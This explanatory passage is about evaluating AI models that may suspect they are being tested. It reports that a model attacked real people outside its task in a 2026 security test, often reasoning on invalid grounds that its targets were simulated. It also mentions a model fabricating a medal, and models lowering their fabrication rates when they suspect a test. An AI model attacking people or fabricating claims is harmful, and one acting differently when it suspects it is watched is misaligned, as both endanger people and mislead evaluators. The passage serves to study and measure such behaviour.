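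Evaluators still have good reason to take bad behaviour in tests seriously. In an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed it was in a simulation. By the same reasoning, a researcher shouldn't excuse a model for inventing a medal just because it thought nobody would rely on the claim.

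A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a comparison between well and poorly documented subjects most when it is more common for one group than the other. Questions about obscure subjects may look more like a test, especially if the subjects are invented. Suppose that suspecting a test halves a model's fabrication rate, and that the model suspects one on 20% of questions about familiar subjects and 80% of questions about obscure ones. True fabrication rates of 5% and 40% would then be measured as 4.5% and 24%, and the rate for obscure subjects would appear to be about five times the rate for familiar ones instead of eight times.

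A researcher can check whether a model treats questions about obscure subjects as a test by announcing the test on a random half of the questions in each familiarity band. If the announcement reduces fabrication much more on familiar subjects, the model may already have been treating the obscure questions as a test. Taking questions from real conversations should help make both bands look ordinary, but this isn't possible with invented subjects such as entermolecule chemistry, because real users have no reason to ask about them.
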